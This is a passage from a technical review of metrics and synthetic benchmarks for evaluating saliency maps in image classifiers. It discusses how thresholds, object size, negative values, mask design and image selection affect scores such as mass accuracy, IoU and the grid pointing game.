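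These results depend heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 60% of the maximum keeps only the highest pixel in map B, raising its precision from 0.25 to 1.00. A threshold of 2% keeps every pixel in map A, lowering its IoU from 1.00 to 0.04. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) shows the same effect in a real comparison. It uses a stricter version of the pointing game from earlier work, a form of precision that counts all the pixels above a threshold. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, scored highest when the selected pixels held less than 67% of the map's total value. Above that level, the paper's own variant of relevance propagation scored highest.

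Cosine similarity needs no threshold. With M_k equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, the formula is

cosine similarity = Σ R_k M_k / (√(Σ R_k²) × √(Σ M_k²))

Map A scores 0.99 and map B scores 0.38. Squaring makes faint values almost disappear, so the 40% of map A's importance that lies in the background lowers its score by only 0.01.

None of these scores depends on how far a stray pixel is from the object. The earth mover's distance does. With the mask scaled to a total of 1, if f_ij is the importance moved from pixel i of the map to pixel j of the mask and d_ij is the distance between them, then

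earth mover's distance = the smallest possible value of Σ f_ij d_ij

A lower distance is better. Map A's distance is 1.3 pixel widths. If map B's three stray pixels each touch a different one of the square's other three pixels, its distance is 0.8, so it scores better than map A. If each stray pixel lies three pixels farther out, map B's distance is 2.6 and map A scores better. A user who wants a rough location might prefer this score, but it gives credit for near misses that would count as errors under a strict reading of the mask.

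| Score | Map A | Map B | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit 4% of the time |
| Mass accuracy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.04 on average |
| IoU, threshold at 40% of maximum | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Precision / recall, same threshold | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 1.3 | 0.8 or 2.6 | 3.2 |

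### Object size and chance

The uniform map in the table gives every pixel the same value and so contains no information. Its mass accuracy is p/N, the share of the image that the object covers. This is 0.04 for the 2 by 2 square and would be 0.36 for a 6 by 6 square, nearly as high as map B's score on the small square. The chance level for cosine similarity is the square root of p/N, which is 0.20 for the small square and 0.60 for the large one. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows the object's size and the score of an uninformative map.

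Objects near the centre of the image raise the chance level, as large objects do. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* includes a baseline that always points at the centre. On VOC07, a collection of ordinary photographs, this baseline scored 69.5% in the pointing game, while relevance propagation on one of the networks scored 68.1%. The baseline was still slightly ahead on a harder subset, in which the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and appeared with another category. Without the baseline, 68.1% would look like a fair success. Placing objects at random removes most of the advantage of pointing at the centre.

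*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared five attribution methods on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. People had marked the animals and the diseased areas, so a low score may mean that the network used other parts of the image. Object size has the same effect as with designed images. The next table gives the paper's rank accuracies for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-18 and adds two simple corrections for chance. The first divides the score by the average mask share. The second is (score − share) / (1 − share), which gives 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect map.

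| Images | Average mask share | Rank accuracy | Score ÷ share | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.347 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 0.228 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 1.4% | 0.029 | 2.1 | 0.02 |

The raw scores fall as the masks get smaller. Dividing by the mask share reverses the order, so the maps of collapsed lungs rank first, but the second correction puts them last again. All three results are close to chance in absolute terms. Since the two corrections can disagree, a benchmark should report the raw score and the mask share alongside any corrected figure.

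A third correction compares averages per pixel. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) uses it to decide which objects people looked at while answering questions about images, but the formula works for any map:

E_in / (E_in + E_out)

Here E_in is the average importance per pixel inside the object's outline box and E_out is the average outside it. A uniform map scores 0.5 whatever the size of the object. With the square as the box, map A scores 0.97 and map B scores 0.94, even though most of map B's importance is outside the square. For small objects, the score removes the effect of size but can give very different maps similar scores near the top of its range.

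Object size can also change how the methods rank. In Arras and colleagues' comparison, the plain gradient came eighth of 11 methods on mass accuracy, with 0.49, while Integrated Gradients came third, with 0.71. When they kept only questions about objects larger than 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels, the gradient rose to 0.82 and overtook Integrated Gradients, at 0.80. Chance explains little of that rise, because the average object covered 2.6% of the image and the largest covered 12.5%. Arras and colleagues suggest that the questions were also easier, because the restriction removed many partly hidden objects. On rank accuracy, Integrated Gradients stayed ahead of the gradient, by 0.65 to 0.55.

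### Negative values and colour channels

Many attribution methods give negative values to pixels that lower the class score. Mass accuracy needs non-negative values, so the experimenter has to convert them, and the choice of conversion can change the score considerably. In the green-square example, network C's gradient is positive on the square and negative around it. Its mass accuracy of 0.50 came from taking absolute values. Squaring gives 0.56, and dropping the negative values gives 1.00. The signed values give no score because they add up to zero.

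Dropping negative values hides any errors in them, which matters because attribution methods do not handle both signs equally well. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, tested methods on specially constructed convolutional and transformer classifiers. It found that the methods' fidelity differed between pixels that raise the output and pixels that lower it, as the earlier work with hand-set weights had also found.

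Cedro and Chlebus propose a score that keeps the signs, called dual-polarity precision. It is the average of two shares:

½ × (share of positive importance inside the mask + share of negative importance outside the mask)

Network C's gradient scores 1.00. A map with random signs scores about 0.5 at any object size, because the two chance levels are p/N and 1 − p/N, which average 0.5. However, the formula assumes that evidence against a class lies off the object. If an unusual part of the object lowers the class score, a map that shows this faithfully gets a lower score.

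The score also penalizes methods that produce no negative values. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its second share is always 0 and its highest possible score is 0.5. On the pet photographs, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best rank accuracy of the five methods, 0.458, and the worst dual-polarity precision, 0.225. The other four scored between 0.500 and 0.508 on precision, which is about chance for maps with both signs. Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline for positive-only maps as 0, but a uniform positive map would score half the mask share, or about 0.15 here. Grad-CAM was therefore the only method clearly above its chance level, despite coming last. Fresz and colleagues, who score grid images, instead count positive and negative values as right or wrong separately, so that other measures can use both.

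A method can also return a map with the signs reversed. On ordinary photographs, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues measured a rank accuracy of 0.63 for Eigen Grad-CAM on one network and 0.24 on another. They noticed that some of its maps were negatives of the correct ones and suggest that this caused the low score. The method uses a principal component, the main pattern of variation in a layer's values. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a low score may come from the software's sign convention, which one line of code could correct.

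Colour raises a similar problem, because most methods give each pixel separate values for red, green and blue. If a pixel has +0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, the sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 0.3 and the sum of squares is 0.18. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* takes the largest absolute value for gradient maps and reports that the mean gave worse results.

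Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and used whichever worked best for each method. Sums of squares usually gave the highest mass accuracy, and the largest absolute value gave the highest rank accuracy. This is fair in one sense, but it shows what a method can achieve when tuned against a known answer, which ordinary users do not have.

Squaring also changes what the score means. Squaring every value in the two example maps raises map A's mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.98 and map B's from 0.40 to 0.57. The best result in the comparison by Arras and colleagues, 0.85 for relevance propagation, is a share of squared importance, so it is not comparable with an unsquared 0.85 from another benchmark.

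### Coarse maps and loose masks

The layer sizes in the network that Arras and colleagues used imply that Grad-CAM starts from a 7 by 7 grid for a 128 by 128 pixel image. Each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the small objects averaged 189, so even a map that peaked in the right cell would spill over the edge of such an object.

This spill lowers mass accuracy more than rank accuracy. On objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM came last on mass accuracy, with 0.29 against the gradient's 0.82, but both scored 0.55 on rank accuracy. Coarseness does not fully explain Grad-CAM's poor results, because a map that was only blurred around the right place would have scored higher than Grad-CAM did over objects of all sizes. Its median rank accuracy there was 0.01, so in half the cases almost none of its highest-valued pixels were on the object.

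Some researchers expand the object mask to allow for coarse maps. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* adds a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because some of the maps it compares are only 7 pixels across on their shorter side before they are enlarged. An object of 30 by 30 pixels then becomes a target of about 60 by 60, which quadruples its area and the chance of a random hit.

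In the 10 by 10 example, a margin of one pixel turns the mask into a 4 by 4 square. If map B's stray pixels touch the original square, its mass accuracy rises from 0.40 to 1.00 while map A's rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so map B now scores higher than map A.

Masks can also end up larger than the object for reasons other than allowing for coarse maps. Arras and colleagues shrank their masks to fit the network's input size and kept every pixel that contained any part of the object, so the masks extended slightly past its edges. The lamps in traffic-light photographs have no sharp edge, so Szczepankiewicz and colleagues made up to four acceptable masks for each image and used the best score. This avoids penalising a map for an arbitrary boundary, but taking the best score can only raise the result.

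A much larger change is to count every object in the scene as correct, including those the question is not about. Arras and colleagues did this to check whether maps at least avoid the empty background. The mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.97, slightly above relevance propagation, which rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Relevance propagation had a clear lead with the narrower mask because it was better at picking out the relevant object, which the wider mask cannot measure.

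### Leaving out wrong and uncertain answers

A mask marks what the network should have used, so it is a poor reference when the network gets the answer wrong. In one example from Arras and colleagues, the network had to name the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". All 11 methods had a mass accuracy of 0.0. The maps suggested that the network had relied on a small brown cylinder instead. If so, the methods were probably right and the mask was wrong. Arras and colleagues therefore scored only correct answers.

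According to DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods, Fan and colleagues recommend a stricter filter that keeps only predictions that are both correct and sufficiently confident. Arras and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by keeping only correct answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999. Mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for relevance propagation and from 0.58 to 0.63 for Guided Backpropagation. The top three methods kept their order, but SmoothGrad gained only 0.01 and fell from fourth to sixth.

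Filtering leaves the images that are easiest for the network, but users often want an explanation precisely when a prediction is doubtful. A benchmark that filters its images should at least report how many it removed, and it should use the same images for every method. Arras and colleagues dropped cases in which Grad-CAM returned an empty map, which excludes some of that method's failures from its score.

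## Benchmarks that place the object at random

Every score that compares a map with a mask needs a mask for each image, and masks drawn by people invite arguments about where an object ends. Researchers who design their own images avoid this, because the program that builds an image can record where it put the element. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw a background, such as a plain colour, a texture or a photograph.
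2. Draw an element from a fixed set, along with its size, colour and rotation.
3. Draw coordinates for the element, and draw again if it would cross the edge or overlap another element.
4. Paste the element into the background and save the pixels it covers as the mask.
5. Set the label from the elements in the image.
6. Train a network on the images and labels, without the masks, and check its accuracy on new images.
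7. Compute a saliency map for each new image and score it against the mask.

Random placement prevents an attribution method from scoring well with the same map every time. Suppose the element is a 10×10-pixel box in a 64×64 image. The box fits in 55 positions across and 55 down. It covers a given pixel near the centre in 10 of the 55 positions in each direction, so in (10/55)² = 3.3% of the images. A method that always put all its importance on that pixel would have an average mass accuracy of 0.033. If the box were always in the same place, such a method could score 1.00. Random placement also prevents the network from checking a few fixed pixels, so it has to learn what the element looks like wherever it appears.

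### How far the element moves, and what the label asks

Six benchmarks use this procedure or something close to it, but the object's position varies much more in some than in others. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) scatter a letter and two boxes over a black image. Domeniconi and colleagues place their six shapes anywhere on the *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The CLEVR-XAI images of Arras and colleagues contain 3 to 10 solid objects at random places on a grey plane. The software produces the masks by rendering each scene again with the lights off and every object in its own colour.

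The object's position varies much less in an8Flower, which Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) introduced in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*. All its images come from one 3D model of a plant. The researchers rendered each class from 40 viewpoints at 300 by 300 pixels, cut five crops of 250 by 250 pixels from each view, and rotated every crop by five angles between 5 and 25 degrees, which gives 1,000 images per class. The plant shifts by at most 50 pixels in each direction between crops of the same view, a fifth of the crop's width. A map that always marked the same area could therefore do considerably better than on the scattered boxes. The 1,000 images contain many near-duplicates, so high accuracy on held-out images is weaker evidence here unless the test uses viewpoints that the network has not seen.

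Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generate images of cells with formulas for circles and rectangles. The cell's centre and rotation are parameters of the program, but the main text gives no range for the centre. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, alter photographs of birds in five ways, but only one alteration, a watermark, varies in position. They place it at random inside a fixed rectangle and use the whole rectangle as the reference region.

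The labels also differ. Only some depend on whether an element is present. The others depend on which of several elements is present, or on a property of one of them.

| Images | What the network has to determine | Where the element can be | Reference region |
|---|---|---|---|
| an8Flower | The colour of a part, or which of two parts the plant has | Near the middle, with small shifts and rotations | The part |
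| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions | The shape, colour, size or material of one object | Anywhere on the plane | The object |
| Letters and boxes | Seven rules, the simplest being whether the large box is present | Anywhere, without overlap | The elements that decide the label |
| Cells | Which of nine cell types is present, or that there is no cell | Centre and rotation set by the program | The distinguishing feature and the rest of the cell, marked separately |
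| Altered bird photographs | Whether the photograph has the alteration | Fixed, except for the watermark | Everywhere the alteration could be |
| Shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes | Which of six shapes is present | Anywhere | The shape |

Asking which element is present has a practical advantage, because every image contains an element and so has a mask. But the network can then classify images by detecting only one of the elements. In one version of an8Flower, the plant has either balls on its flower or thorns on its stem. A network could detect only balls and output "thorns" whenever there are none. For an image with thorns, a faithful map of that network would mark the flower, where the balls would have been, while the mask covers the thorns.

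Zhou and colleagues make the same objection with watermarks on the top or bottom edge of a picture. They solve the problem by using every place that any class's alteration could occupy as the reference. This works if there are few possible places. If the object can be anywhere, the reference would be the entire image and every map would get a perfect score.

### Masks for part of an object

The main versions of an8Flower define the class by colour. In one, the flower has one of six colours. In the other, the colour can be on the flower or the stem, which gives 12 classes. The mask covers the whole coloured part. Oramas and colleagues threshold each map and measure its IoU with the mask, using five-fold cross-validation. Their own method selects the internal filters that best predict each class and traces their responses back to the pixels. It had a higher mean IoU than the existing methods,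 but they acknowledge that, unlike the others, it needs an extra training step and an extra parameter.

A few pixels of a petal are enough to show its colour, so IoU can score a map that fills in the petal higher than a more faithful one. In the 12-class version, the network also needs some sign of which part is coloured, which could come from the outline of the plant around it.

Tjoa and Guan's masks assign 0.9 to the feature that distinguishes a cell from other types, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. The distinguishing feature is the bar for a round cell with a bar across it, and the border colour for three types of rectangular cell. ResNet-34, AlexNet and VGG had average accuracies of 95.1%, 98.0% and 98.6% respectively.

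Tjoa and Guan compared eight attribution methods. They sorted each map's pixels into bands by value and counted a pixel as a true positive only if the mask put it in the same band. Recall was generally low. The maps were speckled, often followed only the edges, and left most of the cell's interior blank. The plain gradient on AlexNet had the highest average recall, because it spread a halo of high values over and around the cell.

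This is weak evidence that the maps were wrong. The labels do not imply that a network should use the cell's interior at all, let alone at a little under half the strength of the bar. Tjoa and Guan say that their masks are subject to human judgement and that there may be no unique definition. A plain round cell differs from the others mainly in what it lacks, so the mask marks its border, which the cells with a bar also have. The scoring also divides each map by its largest absolute value, so one extreme pixel can push all the others below the threshold.

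They also built a network called mabCAM that outputs a class and a heatmap together. Its heatmaps had an average precision and recall above 0.8, while the best precision among the other methods was barely above 0.4. But they trained mabCAM on the masks, so its score shows that a network can learn to draw the regions people chose for it, and is little evidence of whether its classifications depend on those regions. Its classification accuracy was 90.0%, lower than the three ordinary networks'.

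### Picking one object out of several

CLEVR-XAI can test whether a method finds the relevant object or just any object, because the question determines which object matters. An image with one element on a plain background cannot test this. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers that sphere, and another question about the same image has a different mask. The objects come in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes. They often partly hide one another, which Arras and colleagues argue makes the network less likely to recognise a shape by the empty space around it.

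The evaluation has 39,761 simple questions about 10,000 images. The network, a Relation Network, combines an encoded question with features from every pair of places in the image. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. None of the simple questions asks whether an object is present. Some in the separate set of 100,000 complex questions do, but Arras and colleagues left out those with the answer "no" because no object in the scene matches them.

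An object's colour is visible only on the object, but its shape might also show in its shadow, which the masks leave out. Arras and colleagues therefore scored the colour questions separately. On these, relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.85 on all simple questions, and Integrated Gradients had 0.70, compared with 0.71. Shadows and similar clues apparently made little difference to the best methods.

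Their results for wider masks, which cover every object in the scene, make it possible to separate two kinds of error. Dividing a method's mass accuracy for the target by its mass accuracy for all objects gives roughly the share of its object-related importance that falls on the right object:

| Method | On the target | On any object | Target's share of the importance on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
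| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 81% |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 28% |

A method that spread importance evenly over six or seven objects of equal size would give the target about 15%. All five methods scored higher. Integrated Gradients lost most of its score to other objects, while Guided Backpropagation lost more to the background. Importance on another object may not be an error, though, because the network may need to rule out the other candidates to find the tiny cyan sphere, and a Relation Network compares pairs of locations.

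The ranking also depends on tuning, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same masks they used to score it. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.27 instead of 0.71. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the noise level and sample count its inventors suggest, not much better than the plain gradient.

The network answered 93.3% of the complex questions correctly. Arras and colleagues left out questions that involve counting, on which the network did worse, and scored the maps on the objects that a question singles out. Relevance propagation scored 0.82 and Integrated Gradients 0.67, both only slightly lower than on simple questions, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order.

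### When one element changes the role of another

Kim and colleagues found a much larger drop when they made the rule behind the labels more complicated. Their framework, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white elements on black: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. SMERF uses these 12 kinds in seven tasks, which differ in how the elements determine the label.

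Two of the tasks are simple, meaning that one element decides the label. In the first, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In the second, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B, and images without a letter are left out. The other five tasks are complex. In one, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. In the remaining four, one box determines which other element decides the label. The next table shows one of these four tasks.

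| Boxes in the image | Letter | Label | Elements a map should mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only the small one | A | 0 | Letter |
| None, or only the small one | B | 1 | Letter |
| Only the large one | A, B or none | 0 | Large box |
| Both | A, B or none | 1 | Both boxes |

The letter decides the label if the large box is missing and has no effect otherwise, so the correct map for an image with a letter B depends on what else is in the image. Users of saliency maps face the same situation with ordinary photographs, except that they do not know the rule.

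Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each task and checked its accuracy separately on each kind of image. Accuracy was 100% on every kind for the simple tasks, and usually above 95% and never below 90% for the complex ones. A single average could have hidden a network's failure on a rare kind of image.

Their main score is mass accuracy, the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the elements it should mark. They compute the same share for the elements it should avoid, excluding the background. A map succeeds if the first share is above 0.5, and fails by focusing on the wrong element if the second share is larger than the first. They tested ten methods, or 15 counting variants.

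In the simple tasks, most methods scored above 0.5 on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet (an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) did not. Only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded in both tasks on every kind of image with both relevant and irrelevant elements. Guided Backpropagation did poorly here but well on CLEVR-XAI, where the researchers had tuned each method and often squared its values.

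Scores fell as the images contained more objects, even though the rule stayed the same. When a letter appeared next to the large box, part of the map's importance moved from the box to the letter. This did not show up in IoU because Kim and colleagues calculated it from only the highest-scoring pixels, keeping as many as the relevant object has. An irrelevant object can therefore become quite bright without affecting the result. They illustrate this with a map that gives 1 to the relevant object's pixels and 0.8 to an irrelevant object's pixels. Its IoU is a perfect 1.00, although 24% of the importance is on the wrong object.

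Every method's average mass accuracy fell in the complex tasks. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which had done well before, fell to just above 0.5, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Only a variant of relevance propagation succeeded on every kind of image in a complex task, and only in the task with two required boxes. No method's average IoU reached 0.5. This is a somewhat stricter requirement than a mass accuracy of 0.5, because the map and the mask have the same number of selected pixels, so an IoU of 0.5 means that two thirds of the selected pixels are on the right elements.

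In the table's conditional task, most methods succeeded on an image with only the small box, where the letter is the right answer. All methods clearly failed on images with only the large box or with both boxes, where the letter is irrelevant. A method that always marked the letter would have produced the same pattern. The image with the large box and a letter B was the worst case for 13 of the 15 variants, and most of them put more importance on the letter than on the box.

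Kim and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients maps of the same images across tasks. Nearly every map highlighted nearly every element, and the large box sometimes looked most important in the task where only the letter mattered, so a user could not have worked out the rule from these maps.

### Does the drop come from the maps?

A difference in networks might also have affected the maps and lowered the scores in the complex tasks. Kim and colleagues used a larger network for these tasks, with four convolutional layers instead of three, because smaller ones could not learn the rules well enough. However, the scores also dropped when AlexNet and VGG16 were used for both kinds of task.

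A more serious difficulty is that the reference follows the rule as the researchers wrote it, and a network can give the same answers in another way. Consider a network for the conditional task that adds up points and answers 1 if the total is positive:

- The letter B adds 1 and the letter A subtracts 1.
- The large box alone subtracts 2.
- Both boxes together add 2.
- The small box alone adds nothing.

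This network gives the right answer for every kind of image in the table. For the large box with a letter B, the total is −2 + 1 = −1, so the answer is 0. The letter changes the total but not the answer. A map that faithfully showed each element's contribution would put two thirds of its importance on the box and one third on the letter, and the letter's third would count as an error against the reference.

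However, the box must outweigh the letter in any network of this kind, or the answer would be wrong, so the true map would still have a mass accuracy above 0.5. This supports Kim and colleagues' choice of threshold and suggests that maps with most of their importance on the letter were real failures, at least if the trained networks worked roughly this way.

The reference is less secure for the large box with a letter A. The label is 0, and it stays 0 if either the box or the letter disappears. According to the table, a map should mark the box. But every image with an A and no small box has the label 0, so a network could use the letter and never check for the large box. Testing images that differ in one element can't rule this out, because a network that uses the letter gives the same answers as one that checks for the large box. Such tests can only confirm that the network gives the intended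 answers, although Kim and colleagues argue that they ensure it follows the intended reasoning.

The tasks with one deciding element have less of this problem, and they correspond most closely to a presence label. Good scores on them do not carry over to tasks with interacting elements. This matters for real classifiers because nobody knows in advance whether an object determines a network's output by itself or only in combination with others.

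Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with two further changes. First, they trained the network to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. This improved the gradient and SmoothGrad in the simple tasks, but all methods still did worse in the complex ones. Second, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, which generally lowered the scores. For the worst kind of image, every method then scored far below 0.5, even in the simple tasks. Part of this drop may be due to the networks rather than the saliency methods, since finding a white box in a photograph of a stadium requires some comparison with the surrounding pixels.

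### Making sure the background gives nothing away

When the background is a photograph, the researcher has to ensure that it does not help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species and paired similar species. For the main test, they broke the link between photographs and labels by replacing each label with the result of a coin toss, then altered only the photographs with a positive label. The five alterations were blurring the outer part of the picture, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark.

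The species is now useless for predicting the label, so a network that ignores the alteration can expect to be right half the time. It might do better by luck. For N test images and an expected accuracy of at most p*, the probability of at least k correct answers is no more than

Σ (N choose n) × p*ⁿ × (1 − p*)^(N − n), summed from n = k to N

With 200 test images, p* = 0.5 and k = 190, this probability is less than one in 10⁴³. A network with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the alteration.

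An earlier benchmark shows why the object must be placed at random. It matched dogs and birds to particular backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could classify accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, so a saliency map that marked the animal could have been correct even though the benchmark would have counted it as wrong.

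They trained 100 ResNet-34s, each with a random pair of species and a random alteration, and scored the 70 or so that exceeded 95% accuracy. All of a map's importance should fall in the region where the alteration can occur, but none of the five methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, with 69% of its importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Corrected for chance, so that a uniform map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, SHAP's score is (0.69 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.48.

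A method can mark only the pixels that the network uses without being penalised, because the design does not require a map to cover the whole region. The design does depend on nothing outside the region being useful. Zhou and colleagues say that outside features cannot contribute to the high accuracy, but this is too strong for some of the alterations. A dark centre, for example, is easier to recognise when compared with the brightness of the rest of the picture, so the outer pixels can act as suppressors. This objection applies less to the watermark, because its white and black characters are recognisable on their own.

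Another test kept each original label with probability r, which preserved some of the link between species and label. For a nearly perfect classifier, the Shapley value gives the altered region at least 1.5 − r of the total importance, or at least 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP's share for the watermark fell as r rose, as it should. The gradient followed the predicted range only for images that had the watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other alterations, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

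Users most need help with less visible alterations, since they can see the obvious ones for themselves. SHAP became more accurate as the watermark's font size increased from 7 to 15 pixels. The other combinations of method and alteration had no consistent trend, and no method was reliable on faint alterations. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first test an attribution method on a network they have forced to use a known feature.

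Domeniconi and colleagues keep the true labels and make the background uninformative by drawing it from the same collection for all six shapes. If the shapes are equally common, then for any background b and shape s

P(s | b) = P(b | s) × P(s) / P(b) = P(s) = 1/6

because P(b | s) is the same for every shape and so equals P(b).

Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that including background features in a map is "definitely an error". The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that the background cannot identify the shape by itself. A network may also use the pixels next to the shape, as network C does in the green-square example. In a crowded drawing, for instance, those pixels could help it discount nearby lines that look like the shape's edges. A map that assigns some importance to pixels just outside the outline could therefore be faithful.

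### Using the masks to judge scores that need no mask

Most researchers who develop attribution methods test them on ordinary photographs, which have no reference, so they have to use scores that don't need one. Domeniconi and colleagues use their dataset to find out which of these scores to trust. They compute maps for the synthetic images, score each map with and without the mask, and measure the correlation between the two scores. A score that needs no mask is useful if it tends to be high when the map's cosine similarity to the mask is high.

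They ran ten attribution methods on four networks: ResNet-18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, which is a transformer. Five of the methods were class activation maps or close relatives, which they computed from an early layer to get a finer grid than usual. The other five included LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. The scores they examined were:

- **Average Drop** multiplies the image by its map, which darkens the pixels with low importance, and measures how far the class probability falls. A small fall is good.
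- **Complexity** is the average value of the map, with values scaled between 0 and 1. Lower is better.
- **Coherency** is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the darkened image.
- **ADCC** is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop.
- **ROAD** replaces 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels with values blended from their surroundings, once starting from the most important pixels and once from the least important. It averages the difference in class probability between the two orders.

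A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so ADCC should be low for a map that does well on one part at the expense of another. For example, the all-white map leaves the image unchanged and has a perfect Average Drop, but its complexity is 1, so its ADCC is close to 0.

A uniform grey map defeats this safeguard. Domeniconi and colleagues gave every pixel the value 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map only halves the image's brightness, and the network usually still recognises the object. If Average Drop is 0, complexity is 0.5 and the recomputed map is the same as before, then

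ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75

On 1,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the grey map's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real attribution methods, but its ROAD score was low. Nearly all the map's pixels have the same value, so removing the "most important" ones first is no different from removing the "least important" ones first.

Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the harmonic mean and called the result ARCC. ARCC had the highest correlation with cosine similarity on the synthetic images. On FunnyBirds, where the reference comes from removing parts of a bird, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good. Average Drop, though widely used, had the lowest correlation.

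The poor result for Average Drop is convincing because it agrees with the grey-map test, which does not depend on any mask. The advantage of ARCC over ROAD is less certain. ARCC's complexity term gives higher scores to compact maps, and the masks in the synthetic dataset are compact because many of the shapes are small. Cosine similarity is also higher for maps concentrated on a small area. The two scores could therefore agree partly because both are higher for compact maps, whether or not the network used only the pixels of the shape. That would also explain why ARCC had no clear advantage on FunnyBirds.

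## Benchmarks built from grids of images

Benchmarks with randomly placed elements usually require researchers to train a network on specially designed images. Grid benchmarks instead test networks that already classify ordinary photographs. The researcher fills the cells of a grid with whole images of different classes, such as a cat, a sports car, a bird and a classroom, and gives the grid to the network as one large image. An attribution method then computes a map for one class, say the cat, and the importance in that map should fall in the cat's cell.

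The usual score is mass accuracy with the cell as the mask, counting only positive importance:

localisation score = (positive importance in the matching cell) / (positive importance in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its importance evenly over an n by n grid scores 1/n², which is 1/4 in a 2 by 2 grid and 1/9 in a 3 by 3 grid. This chance level is the same for every image, regardless of the object's size. In tests on ordinary photographs, the chance level varies with the object's size and can be high. In the 2026 comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, a random point fell inside the object's outline box 61% of the time.

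The cells are always in the same places, but the class in each cell changes from one grid image to the next, so a method that always marked the top left cell would do no better than chance on average. Most of these tests use a network that was not trained on grids. Convolutional networks can still process a grid because they slide the same filters over an image of any size and pool the results from all positions.

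### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced the grid pointing game in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* to evaluate a new type of network, the CoDA-Net. They built 3 by 3 grids from CIFAR-10 and TinyImagenet, two collections of small photographs. Each class appears at most once in a grid, so a single grid can test a map for each of its nine classes. The test uses all the positive importance in a map, whereas the original pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest importance.

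Böhle and colleagues used only the images that the network classified most confidently, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImagenet. They reason that a map can be expected to single out an image only if the network classifies that image correctly when it is shown alone. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), a later paper on a related network design, describes how the images for its 500 grids were selected. For each grid, the researchers drew a random set of classes and took the most confidently classified unused image from each class.

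A CoDA-Net's class score is a sum of contributions from each pixel, and these contributions form a built-in saliency map. These maps scored higher than those from every other method Böhle and colleagues tried on the same network, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The scores also rose with the "temperature", a training setting that pushes the network's weights to align more closely with patterns in the image. Raising the temperature from 10 to 1,000 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 93.2%.

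A low localisation score can reflect the network as well as the attribution method. Maps from a low-temperature network have lower localisation scores because the network spreads its positive contributions over more of the grid. These maps are just as exact as the others, since the contributions add up to the class score at every temperature.

### Focus

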